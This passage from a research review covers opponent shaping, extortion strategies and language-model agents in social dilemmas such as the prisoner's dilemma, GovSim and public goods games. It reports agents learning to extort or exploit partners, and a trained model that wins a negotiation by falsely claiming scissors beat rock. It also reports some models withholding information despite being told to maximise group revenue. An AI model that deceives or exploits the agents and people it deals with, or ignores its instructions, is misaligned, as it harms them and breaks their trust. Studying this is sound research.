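A developer who cares only about points does better with LOLA, whichever method the other developer uses. Unconditional kindness lacks this advantage and leaves developers in a prisoner's dilemma of their own. Going one step further and assuming that the partner uses LOLA did not help, as an agent that did so earned only 1.83 against a LOLA agent.

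The rule also worked in the Coin Game, where a red and a blue agent move around a grid collecting coins. An agent earns 1 point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Independent learners took every coin they could reach, while about 80% of the coins LOLA agents took were their own colour.

These results depend on strong assumptions about the partner. Basic LOLA needs access to the partner's parameters. When agents in the Coin Game had to estimate them from behaviour, the share of own-colour coins fell to about 60%. LOLA also assumes the partner is an independent learner, which is false whenever two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent assumes it can shape the other without having to adapt to being shaped itself.

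### Shaping with fewer assumptions

Alternatively, the shaper can discover by trial and error how its partner learns. In model-free opponent shaping, which Christopher Lu and colleagues introduced in 2022, the partner updates itself after each game. The shaper updates itself only after many games and tries to maximise its total reward across all of them. Cooperating in one game can increase this total if it changes what the partner does in a later one. The shaper does not need to know the partner's learning rule, because it sees its effects in the partner's later play.

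In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) found that this method gives the shaper a distorted signal when the partner learns from a batch of games played in parallel. A single action by the shaper has only a small effect on the partner's update, but that update changes the partner's play in every game of the batch. The method gives too much weight to the reward from the current game and so misses most of the later benefit. Their new rule counts later rewards from all the parallel games. With the same neural network in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, groups trained by the new rule learned to cooperate, while groups trained by the older method ended up defecting.

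Another alternative is Advantage Alignment, which Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, derived from two assumptions about the partner: that it tries to maximise its own return, and that it chooses an action more often the more return it expects from it. The method uses advantages. An action's advantage is the difference between the return expected after that action and the return the agent could expect before choosing. Ordinary learners make an action more likely in proportion to its advantage *A*₁. Under Advantage Alignment, the agent replaces *A*₁ with

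*A*₁ + βγ × (the agent's own past advantages, discounted and summed) × *A*₂

where *A*₂ is the partner's advantage at the same step, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the shaping. The sign of the added term depends on how things have gone so far:

| The agent's recent results | Action that benefits the partner | Action that harms the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | More likely | Less likely |
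| Worse than expected | Less likely | More likely |

For example, suppose β and γ are both 1, and cooperating has an advantage of −0.5 for the agent and +1 for its partner. If the agent's past advantages add up to +2, the total is −0.5 + 2 × 1 = 1.5, and the agent will cooperate more. If they add up to −2, the total is −2.5, and it will cooperate less. The agent thus learns a form of direct reciprocity without simulating its partner's learning steps. Duque and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, LOLA's second term has a similar form, with the two agents' advantages multiplied together.

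They tested the method in a seven-player version of Harvest, with five copies of the trained agent and two agents that took as much as they could. On a scale where an agent acting at random scores 0 and a strong selfish agent scores 1, the copies averaged 1.63, and no other method they tested scored above 0.94. This result is the best evidence that shaping can work in larger groups, although the researchers picked the best of ten trained agents for the test. Like most of the social preferences described earlier, the method needs information about the partner's rewards during training.

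### Extortion

A shaper that faces an independent learner can do better than tit-for-tat. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* recounts that in 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson proved that a player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma who looks only at the previous round can enforce a linear relationship between the two players' payoffs. Some strategies that do this are extortionate. An extorter's long-run payoff rises by χ points for every point its partner's rises, where χ is greater than 1.

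With the payoffs used here, an extorter achieves χ = 2 by cooperating 80% of the time after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. The extorter then cooperates 80% as often as its partner, whatever strategy the partner uses. If the partner cooperates in a fraction *q* of rounds, the partner earns 1 + 0.6*q* and the extorter earns 1 + 1.2*q*.

| Partner's cooperation | Partner's payoff | Extorter's payoff |
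|---|---|---|
| Never | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Half the time | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Always | 1.6 | 2.2 |

The partner's best response is to always cooperate, even though the extorter then gains twice as much as the partner does over the mutual-defection payoff. The extorter also gets more than the 2 points it would get from mutual cooperation. A harsher extorter that repays only 60% of cooperation would earn 2.4 and leave its partner 1.2. At 50% or below, the partner gains nothing by cooperating. At χ = 1 the strategy becomes tit-for-tat, as noted in *The evolutionary extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks*, so extortion and fair reciprocity differ only in how generously a player repays cooperation.

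Extortion also works on people. In the laboratory experiments of *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played against computer programs. When sessions were long and people knew they were facing a computer, extortionate programs outscored generous ones. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged a higher score than mutual cooperation would have given them.

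### From extortion to cooperation

Meulemans and colleagues used extortion to explain why shapers sometimes cooperate with one another. They first trained a shaper against independent learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. It learned to extort them even when it started out always defecting, because it could observe that changing its own play made the learners more cooperative.

Next, two shapers that had learned extortion trained against each other, and both became cooperative. The table above suggests why. An agent facing that extorter earns 1 plus 0.6 times its own rate of cooperation, so it gains by cooperating more. When both agents are extorters, both have this incentive. If neither changed its strategy, each would cooperate only 80% as often as the other, so both would end up defecting. Each can therefore gain by becoming more forgiving.

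In a final experiment, shapers trained in a mixed population of independent learners and other shapers learned to cooperate with one another. The independent learners gave them an incentive to move from defection to extortion, and the other shapers gave them an incentive to move from extortion to cooperation. A population of only shapers remained in mutual defection. Shapers update only after many games, so two shapers do not see each other learn during those games and have no evidence that their conduct changes what a partner learns.

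The same account explains why LOLA agents cooperate if each looks a few learning steps ahead, but not if each looks many steps ahead. Each agent models its partner as an independent learner that starts from the partner's current strategy. After a few steps, the modeled learner still resembles the partner, which is itself an extorter, so both incentives are present. After many steps, the modeled learner has become easy to extort, so each agent tries to extort the other. Meulemans and colleagues confirmed this by training a new independent learner against one of these far-sighted LOLA agents, which extorted the learner.

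They also tested their method in a two-player version of Clean Up in which agents can freeze each other for a while. Shapers trained in a mixed population divided the cleaning more fairly and froze each other less often than agents trained by other methods. But shapers trained only against independent learners got those learners to do most of the cleaning. The learners still earned more than they did against agents trained by the other methods, because the cleaner river let them harvest more apples.

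### Cooperation from varied partners

All these methods need either a special learning rule or a division of agents into fast and slow learners. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) showed in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce cooperation without either if agents train with sufficiently varied partners.

Each game was a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds. A learner played half of its games against another learner and half against an agent with a fixed strategy. A fixed strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The researchers drew each probability at random between 0 and 1. The learners received no identifiers, so they had to use a partner's moves to work out what kind of partner it was. Each learner had a small recurrent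 neural network, which could remember the whole game so far.

The researchers tried two learning methods. One was advantage actor-critic, a standard method in which each agent simply learns to maximise its own reward. The other was a new method in which each agent learns to predict how games unfold and chooses actions by simulating the next 15 rounds. With both methods, the learners learned to cooperate with one another in ten repetitions of the experiment.

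To explain this, Weis and colleagues first trained an agent only against random fixed strategies. Since each game brought a new partner, the agent learned to identify its partner's strategy during the game and switch to the best response. This is called in-context learning, because the agent's behaviour changes with what it has seen while its neural network stays the same. Within a single game, this agent adapts much as Meulemans and colleagues' independent learner did from one game to the next.

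The researchers then froze this agent and trained a new one against it, and the new agent learned to extort it. When two such extorters trained against each other, they became more cooperative, both within a game and from one game to the next. In the full experiment, all these pressures operate at once. The fixed strategies give learners a reason to stay adaptable, this adaptability makes the learners vulnerable to extortion, and mutual extortion leads them to cooperate.

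The last step was less reliable with the standard method. Two extorters trained this way moved toward cooperation at first, but in some repetitions they later fell back into mutual defection. The researchers attribute this to unstable training.

### When agents know who they are facing

Weis and colleagues also ran two variations, and the learners ended in mutual defection in both. In one, learners trained only with other learners. They had no need to recognise different strategies, so they did not learn to adapt during a game, and a partner could not extort them without that adaptation.

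In the other variation, the researchers identified each learner's partner to it at the start of the game, and this eliminated cooperation. If the partner had a fixed strategy, the learner received that strategy in full, as a list of the probabilities of each action in all five situations. If the partner was another learner, the list contained only zeros. This kind of identification differs from being recognised by others, which usually makes people cooperate more.

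With this information, a learner didn't need to learn from its partner's moves. It could pick the best response to a fixed strategy before the first round. It could recognize another learner by the list of zeros and play against it with a separate strategy, which never had to adapt. An agent that doesn't adapt can't be extorted into cooperating, and the games between learners became much like those in the first variation.

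The experiment therefore provides little evidence about identifiability, because the learners had no names or records and could not tell one another apart. The list of zeros was closer to a group label, since it marked the partner as a learner without indicating how that learner behaved. The variation also disclosed the fixed strategies and marked the learners at the same time, so it cannot show which change caused the defection. Researchers could test this by marking the learners without disclosing any strategies. They could also give every agent a lasting name, which would reveal nothing about its strategy until the agents had played together.

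### Shaping between language models

Language models can also shape one another. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted model-free shaping to language models in a method called ShapeLLM. Two copies of the small Gemma 2 model each chose an action by replying with a single letter. The partner updated itself after every 20 rounds, and the shaper after every 100. The shaper's prompt also included a running count of how often each outcome had occurred.

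In this prisoner's dilemma, an agent got 4 points for defecting on a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. Two independent learners ended in mutual defection, with 1 point each. When one of the two agents was a shaper, it averaged 3.96 points per round and its partner 0.10. The shaper kept its partner cooperating while gradually cooperating less itself. When the partner started out less cooperative, the shaper cooperated for longer before exploiting it.

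This is worse for the partner than extortion. An extorter leaves its partner with at least the mutual-defection payoff, so the extorter could earn at most about 3.67 in this game. ShapeLLM's partner would have earned more by always defecting. The partner probably didn't learn this because it had almost stopped trying defection by the end of training.

Garcia Segura and colleagues also report cases in which shaping helped both players. In a stag hunt, each player averaged 3.96 points with a shaper, compared with 1.30 without one. In a prisoner's dilemma, both cooperated nearly all the time, but only after the researchers raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, which gave it a reason to prefer mutual cooperation to exploitation. When they instead rewarded the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs, it cooperated while its partner defected. They did not train two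 shapers against each other, which led to cooperation in the experiments with smaller networks.

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, used Advantage Alignment, partly because LOLA is impractical for language models: the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of parameters. They first trained several models with ordinary reinforcement learning in three two-player games, and all of them learned to play greedily.

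One of the games, Trust-and-Split, involves conversation. In each round, two agents divide ten coins. Each coin is worth 10 points to one agent and 1 point to the other, depending on who holds the winning hand in rock-paper-scissors. Each agent sees only its own hand, sends one message, and then states how many coins it wants. The agents average 50 points each per round if they tell the truth and give all the coins to the one who values them more. If both always demand everything, they split the coins equally and average 27.5. Agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning told the truth about their hands and then demanded every coin.

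The researchers compared these greedy agents with agents trained to maximise the sum of both players' rewards and with agents trained by Advantage Alignment. All the agents used the same 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen 2.5.

| Agent | Against a copy of itself | Against a greedy agent | The greedy agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Trained on the sum of rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
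| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Agents trained with Advantage Alignment gave up some of the gains from cooperation in return for protection against greedy partners. They were not entirely fair, however. When paired with the unconditional cooperators trained on the sum of rewards, they earned 44.9 points while their partners earned 37.1.

Piche and colleagues also used ordinary reinforcement learning to train an agent against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model that used little reasoning. The smaller model learned to exploit it, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins. This was not opponent shaping, because GPT-OSS-120B did not change during training. When the researchers trained another agent against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent learned to cooperate, because greedy play no longer increased its reward.

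### Whether this approach scales

Weis and colleagues call their approach scalable because large models already adapt to context and learn from varied data. Their evidence comes from small networks playing one game with two players and two actions, always for 100 rounds. When players know which round is the last, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, and the researchers relied on their networks being too small to exploit this. A more capable agent might learn to defect in the last round, then in the one before it, and so on.

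None of the language-model experiments repeated the method of Weis and colleagues. Piche and colleagues came closest, by training agents against both current and earlier versions of themselves. In one of their games, a negotiation without messages, Advantage Alignment produced greedy agents unless the training included earlier versions. Variety therefore mattered, but when the researchers kept the earlier versions and removed the shaping term, every run ended in greedy play. Past versions of one model may be too similar to produce the effect that Weis and colleagues found with random strategies. Still, the result shows that some variety and a model capable of in-context learning are not enough to prevent greedy play.

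Shaping language models is also unreliable so far. Agents became greedy in two of the eight Advantage Alignment runs. When Piche and colleagues applied the same settings to a different model, Olmo 3, all three runs broke down and the model began producing malformed answers. Every experiment described here except the seven-player Harvest had two players per game. Shaping is likely to be harder in larger groups, where each agent's behaviour has less influence on what any other agent learns.

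A shaper exploits its partner when it can, so better shaping methods would not necessarily bring more cooperation. Whether it cooperates depends on the partner's ability to retaliate or shape it in return. Independent learners and unconditional cooperators can do neither, and ShapeLLM's partner ended up far worse off than under mutual defection. The risk of exploitation is greatest for agents that keep learning from interactions after deployment, because a shaper can influence them without access to their code. Developers of such agents would need to test them against partners trained to exploit them, since an agent that cooperates with copies of itself may still be easy to exploit.

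## How language-model agents play social dilemmas

The learners described so far acquired their strategies by playing. In most experiments with language models, the models don't train on the game first, so their play reflects their general training and the wording of the prompt.

Sensible play differs between one-shot games, repeated games and shared resources. Defecting always earns more in a one-shot game, but cooperating may earn more in a repeated one, at least until the last round if both players know when it is. Agents sharing a resource also have to work out how much they can safely take, and may ruin it through miscalculation rather than greed.

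### Early experiments with repeated games

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had three OpenAI models play ten-round games. In one prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 faced a scripted partner that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine, and GPT-4 never cooperated again after that defection. Changing the names of the options, their order or the currency made no difference. When the researchers told GPT-4 every move the partner would make, it defected in all ten rounds, which earns the most against a partner that will cooperate regardless. But when they told it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, it went back to cooperating in round 3.

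A year later, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, found more lenient behaviour in two of three models. Each game lasted 100 rounds, and the prompt told the model to get as many points as possible in the long run. The partner cooperated with a fixed probability whatever the model did, so defecting every time would have scored highest. Llama 3 came close to this, cooperating less than 30% of the time unless its partner always cooperated, in which case it nearly always did too. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were much more forgiving, and nearly always cooperated once their partner did so more than about 60% of the time.

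Fontana and colleagues conclude that these two models are more cooperative than people. The comparison is loose because their human data came from earlier experiments, in which people faced partners who could respond to them. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, matched their prompts to established human experiments and also found that open models generally cooperate more than people.

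### A shared fishery

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of one model fish in a shared lake. The numbers are the same as in the anglers' pond described earlier, but with tons and months in place of single fish and seasons. Each month the agents privately decide how much to catch, learn what everyone caught, and then talk freely. The fishery collapses if fewer than 5 tons remain, and a run counts as surviving if the fishery lasts 12 months. Two other versions replace the fish with pasture or clean river water but keep the same numbers.

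Five agents that each take 10 tons a month end the year with 120 tons each. If they instead empty the lake in the first month, they get 20 each. The table gives averages over 15 runs per model, five in each version.

| Model | Runs that survived | Months survived | Total catch per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 9.3 | 66 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 47% | 6.9 | 59 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 6.6 | 62 |
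| Qwen 110B | 20% | 4.5 | 36 |
| GPT-4 | 7% | 3.9 | 32 |
| Eight others | 0% | 1.0 to 1.8 | 20 to 24 |

In the worst results, the agents ended up with about a sixth of what they could have had, which is hard to call greed. Piatti and colleagues think that most models failed to predict the effects of their catches. They found that survival improved significantly when they asked the agents to consider what would happen if everyone did the same. However, the added sentence, as printed in the *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), also gives the largest sustainable catch, and that number may have helped the agents more than the moral principle did.

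Piatti and colleagues also compared runs with and without the monthly discussion and report that communication reduced overuse by 21%. About 62% of what the agents said was negotiation. Talking can help more here than in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because the agents have to agree on a limit and will see the next month whether everyone has kept to it.

The agreements were fragile, though. In another test, four GPT-4o agents had three months to establish a norm before a fifth joined, instructed to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The share of surviving runs fell from 53% to 33%, and the average catch fell by almost half. In some runs the others persuaded the newcomer to take less. All these models are now at least two years old, so the survival rates are those of 2024 agents rather than current ones.

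### The last round of a repeated game

The largest recent survey is Affonso (2026), *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, which tests 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Most games last ten rounds, and the prompt includes the payoffs, the full history of play and the number of rounds. The sample prompt for the prisoner's dilemma does not give the model a goal. The models behaved similarly in games of coordination and competition, but their cooperation rates in social dilemmas ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

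The models differed most in the final round, when a partner can no longer retaliate. People playing such games cooperate in about 10 to 20% of final rounds. Affonso found three patterns among the models. The last two columns of the table give the total an agent would earn over ten rounds by following each pattern perfectly, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

| Pattern | Example | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in round 10 | Points against tit-for-tat | Points against the same pattern |
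|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defecting throughout | GPT-5 Nano | Under 3% | Under 3% | 12 | 10 |
| Cooperating to the last round | Claude Opus 4.6 | At least 99% | 57% | 20 | 20 |
| Defecting only in the last round | Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 0% | 21 | 19 |

Defecting only at the end is the best reply to tit-for-tat. Defecting throughout is a poor strategy in a repeated game unless the partner would defect anyway. Gemini 3 Pro still cooperated more than 54% of the time in round 9, then its cooperation dropped abruptly to zero. Its written reasoning also changed, from words like "trust" and "reputation" to "strategic" and "defect".

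Affonso suggests that the Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that they may simply not apply last-round logic. A simpler explanation is that Opus 4.6 treats the last round like any other. It cooperated 92.8% of the time after a partner had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a partner had defected. At those rates, it would cooperate in 57% of final rounds if about 60% of its partners had cooperated in round 9. That share is plausible because Opus 4.6 played only against scripted strategies, some of which always defect. If so, its partners' behaviour caused much of the fall from 99% to 57%.

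The gap between 57% and 0% is fairly trustworthy because Gemini 3 Pro played the same kinds of partner, although Affonso ran each pairing of a frontier model with a scripted strategy only once. Comparisons with the smaller models are less reliable because the smaller models also played one another.

The survey also shows that cooperation can change quickly across a developer's models. Among OpenAI's small models, it fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. Affonso calls the developer the best predictor of cooperation, but it predicts little for OpenAI and Google, since rates vary by about 50 percentage points within each company. It predicts cooperation better for Anthropic, whose four larger models all fall between 69% and 72%.

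### What longer memory does

The record of ten rounds fits easily into a prompt. An agent that deals with the same partner for months would have a much longer record. In theory, the extra length should not hurt, since an agent can always ignore old rounds, as tit-for-tat does by using only the latest one.

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with seven open models in four repeated games of up to 500 rounds. Each model played against copies of itself. The researchers told the models that each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another, and instructed them to aim for long-term reward and to reason before choosing. They varied the number of past rounds included in the prompt from 0 to 80.

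Cooperation fell as memory grew in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, and stayed at 95% or more in the other ten. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when it could see the past two rounds and 21% when it could see the past 80. Having no memory usually reduced cooperation too, because an agent that cannot see what its partner did cannot reciprocate. Where longer memory reduced cooperation, the peak typically came at five rounds of memory or fewer.

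Liu and colleagues attribute this to old defections staying in the prompt. A stray defection provokes retaliation, and an agent can see both for up to 80 rounds, whereas an agent with a two-round memory soon stops seeing them. When the researchers replaced the history with an equally long one made up of invented cooperative rounds, cooperation largely recovered, so the content of the history had reduced cooperation rather than the length of the prompt.

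They also fine-tuned one model, Mistral-7B, on examples of reasoning about future consequences in the public goods game. With 80 rounds of memory, its cooperation rate rose by between 15 and 79 percentage points across the four games, three of which were absent from the training examples. But 98% of those examples ended in a decision to cooperate, so the model may have learned to favor cooperation as well as to think ahead.

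Showing a model more of the game's history can make it more cooperative. When Fontana and colleagues paired Llama 2 with a partner that always defected, it learned to defect within about ten rounds. It kept defecting if the prompt included only the last ten rounds, but if the prompt included the whole game, it drifted back to full cooperation after round 50, even though its partner was still defecting. The length of the history made little difference to how much Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 cooperated.

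### Does reasoning make models less cooperative?

Liu and colleagues found that long memory often reduced cooperation less when models answered without reasoning first. This fits a broader claim that reasoning makes language models selfish. The title of Li and Shirado's *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) comes from a study in which people who decided quickly cooperated more, a finding that other researchers dispute.

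Reasoning lowered GPT-4o's cooperation when nothing else changed. Li and Shirado had it play a one-shot public goods game with four players, without giving it a goal. It contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly, but in only about a third when it first wrote out 15 steps of reasoning. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again also more than halved its cooperation.

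They then compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same developers. The table gives the number of trials out of 100 in which each model cooperated in one-shot games.

| Ordinary model / reasoning model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95 / 16 | 96 / 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96 / 3 | 100 / 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 3 / 0 | 23 / 0 |
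| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 100 / 96 | 99 / 93 |

The reasoning model cooperated less in every pair, but cooperation collapsed only in the first two. DeepSeek-V3 mostly defected even without reasoning, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still mostly cooperated with reasoning on. The Claude comparison best isolates the effect of reasoning because it uses the same model with a setting switched on or off, whereas GPT-4o and o1 may differ in many other ways. In two similar comparisons from Affonso's repeated games, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 39 to 40% of the time with or without extended thinking, and Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without it and 26.5% with it.

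If reasoning were the cause, more reasoning might also be expected to reduce cooperation further. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens and chose between two groups, one of which let members spend tokens to reward or punish each other. The prompt stated no goal. Ordinary models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, compared with 18.3 for people in the experiment on which the game was based. The reasoning models contributed less, from 5.4 for o1-mini to 12.6 for o3-mini on its highest reasoning setting.

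o3-mini contributed more on average at higher reasoning effort: 9.3 tokens at the low setting, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. At the high setting, about two thirds of its choices were large contributions and 30% were free riding. Groups also earned the least at that setting, probably because of punishment, since each punishment token takes three tokens from its target. Greater effort seems to have made o3-mini's play more extreme rather than more selfish.

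Adding reasoning models to a group can reduce the group's total earnings. In a ten-round public goods game, Li and Shirado found that groups of four GPT-4o agents earned about five times as much as groups of four o1 agents. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free riding, and GPT-4o contributed less often as the rounds went on. Total earnings fell with each additional o1 agent. Li and Shirado did not tell the models that the game would continue, so o1 had no clear reason to build a reputation.

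The phrase "calculated greed" also implies that models withhold help because they gain by it. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, mentioned earlier, tested models without that motive, since agents lost nothing by helping. Ten copies of a model each had two tasks at a time, and each task required pieces of information that other agents held. An agent that sent a piece kept its own copy. The researchers told all agents to maximise the group's total revenue. To separate unwillingness from incompetence, they also did runs in which the system automatically made every request, leaving the agents to decide whether to answer, and runs in which it automatically answered every request. The figures are percentages of the output under perfect play.

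| Model | Agents request and answer | System makes the requests | System answers the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |

OpenAI's three models did almost perfectly when the system answered requests for them, so they understood the task. Their groups failed because agents didn't send what others asked for. The evidence for this explanation is convincing for GPT-5-mini, which answered only 45% of requests in ordinary play. It is weaker for o3-mini, which answered 95% of requests when the agents made them and did worse only when the system made all the requests. The large number of automatic requests may have changed its behaviour.

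These agents gained nothing by withholding, so self-interest can't explain why they did it. Reasoning alone can't explain it either, because Gemini 2.5 Pro also reasons and shared almost everything. Across the eight models tested, general capability did not correlate significantly with the group's output. The reluctant models shared more when they received a small bonus for each piece they sent, which suggests that they were responding to their own payoffs despite the instruction to maximise the group's.

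Finally, the claim depends on models cooperating when they don't use reasoning, which they no longer reliably do. The recent models that Tewolde and colleagues tested defected in one-shot games even without reasoning. However, Tewolde and colleagues prompted the models to maximise points, and Li and Shirado did not, so both findings can be true.

Reasoning clearly reduced cooperation in several models from 2024 and early 2025, but it doesn't always do so. It probably helps a model identify defection as the higher-payoff choice. Whether the model then defects seems to depend on how its developer trained it and on the instructions in the prompt.

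### Selfishness or obedience

To find out whether a model defects only because its prompt tells it to maximise its points, researchers can give it the same game with and without that instruction.

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) used a collective-risk game. Six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool. If the pool reaches 120, an average of 20 per player, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe destroys all their savings with a known probability. When that probability is zero, contributing costs the contributor and benefits nobody.

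The table shows what copies of one model contributed on average, out of 40, when there was no risk. Both prompts used neutral wording, but one added that the player was in a paid experiment and cared only about its own final payoff.

| Model | No goal stated | Selfish goal stated |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 |
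| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

The stated goal changed the outcome almost completely or by a large margin for three of the five models. Their defection under that prompt is best understood as obedience. Their contributions without it look like a habit of contributing one's share, and aren't evidence of kindness because the units benefited no one.

Obedience can't be the whole explanation, because some models defect when nobody has told them to maximise anything. GPT-5 Nano did so in Affonso's survey, and o1 did in Li and Shirado's games. Such models might be selfish, or they might treat a list of payoffs as an implicit instruction to score as many points as possible. When GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning for Li and Shirado, one example ended with a step about ensuring self-interest, which the prompt had not mentioned. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by instructing the same models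 to maximise the group's points. Huynh and colleagues did not include that condition. The zero-cost study included such an instruction, and some models still withheld help.

### Cooperating without weighing the stakes

Huynh and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether agents adjust to the size of the risk. At a 10% risk, a player who contributes 20 units to a successful pool keeps 20 for certain, while a player in a group that contributes nothing keeps 36 on average. At a 90% risk, that average falls to 4. The group does better to contribute nothing when the risk is below 50%, and to contribute exactly the target amount when it is above 50%.

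Under the original prompt, which called the loss a "disaster" and hinted at an equal split, four of the five models contributed about 20 units at every positive level of risk. Grok 4.20 contributed far more, and its contributions didn't vary consistently with risk. In the human experiment with the same rules, groups reached the target in half of the games at 90% risk and in none at 10%. Three of the models mostly answered correctly when asked separately which strategy paid more, but still contributed the same amount. Strong risk aversion could justify contributing at 10% risk, but not at zero risk.

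With the selfish goal stated, only GPT-5.6 Luna clearly responded to the size of the risk, contributing 8 units at 10% risk and 20 at 90%. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed nothing at zero risk but about 20 units at 10%.

The researchers also grouped each model with five scripted partners. When the partners never contributed, the group couldn't reach the target, so the best choice was to contribute nothing. All five models contributed something, from about 8 units for Claude Haiku 4.5 to about 31 for Grok 4.20. Some early contributions make sense for an agent that doesn't yet know how its partners will play. But Qwen3-235B and Grok 4.20 each contributed more than 10 units after the target had become unreachable. The prompt didn't display the running total, so arithmetic errors may account for part of this.

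The study's title slightly overstates the result, because most of the models did respond to their partners. For all except Grok 4.20, the partners' behaviour explained at least 69% of the variation in contributions, while the risk and its interaction with partner type explained at most 5%. But the models played optimally in only 186 of 1,000 games, and in all of those the optimum was an equal share, which they tended to contribute anyway.

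Success among copies of one model is weak evidence of how mixed groups will do. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reached the target every time, nearly always by contributing exactly 2 units each per round. When Qwen3-235B took one of the six places, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen3-235B usually contributed its share for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, and the others had contributed nothing extra to cover the shortfall.

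Within a group, whoever contributes less always earns at least as much as those who contribute more, so an operator who kept the best earner from each group would tend to choose Qwen3-235B. When the researchers simulated this selection in a population of six at 90% risk, groups reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if the operator picked models at random. In a population of 30 with randomly mixed groups, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite when the risk was moderate or high, because an agent's earnings then depended more on whether its groups succeeded than on whether it outearned their other members.

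## Repetition, mediators and contracts as ways to make cooperation pay

Social preferences, opponent shaping and careful prompting are all meant to produce cooperation by changing the agent. A designer can instead leave agents selfish and change the rules so that cooperating earns them more. This approach doesn't rely on every developer building a kind agent, and it should still work as agents get better at pursuing their own payoffs.

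Tewolde and colleagues set two conditions for a device of this kind. Players must remain free to take any action available in the original game, and the device can't add points from outside, so it can't simply reward cooperation with extra points. Talking beforehand meets both conditions but doesn't solve the prisoner's dilemma.

### The cooperative AI programme

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) proposed a field of research on helping people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. They list four capabilities that cooperation needs: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments, and building institutions such as norms and legal systems. In one of their examples, a car needs to cross several lanes of busy traffic, and another driver would make room if the car could commit to moving along rather than staying in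 that driver's lane. The paper led to a $15 million foundation for such research, according to GovAI's page on the paper.

Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, argue that the field needs a game theory of advanced AI agents, because giving each agent good goals is not enough. In their example, which economists call the traveller's dilemma, two agents jointly provide a service that is only as good as its weaker part. Each agent chooses a quality from 0 to 7 for its part. Its score is the quality of the service, plus 4 points if it chose the lower quality or 2 if they tied. If both choose 7, each scores 9. But an agent that drops to 6 scores 10, and its partner then gains by dropping to 5. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0 and score 2. With enough quality levels, this happens even if the bonus is tiny compared with the range of quality, so two agents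 that want almost exactly what people want can still provide the worst possible service.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) lists conflict between agents as a risk. Tewolde and colleagues present their benchmark, CoopEval, as progress on the research directions proposed in that paper.

### Repetition

Suppose two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma, with probability δ of playing another round after each one. Both use permanent retaliation, which means they cooperate until someone defects and then defect forever.

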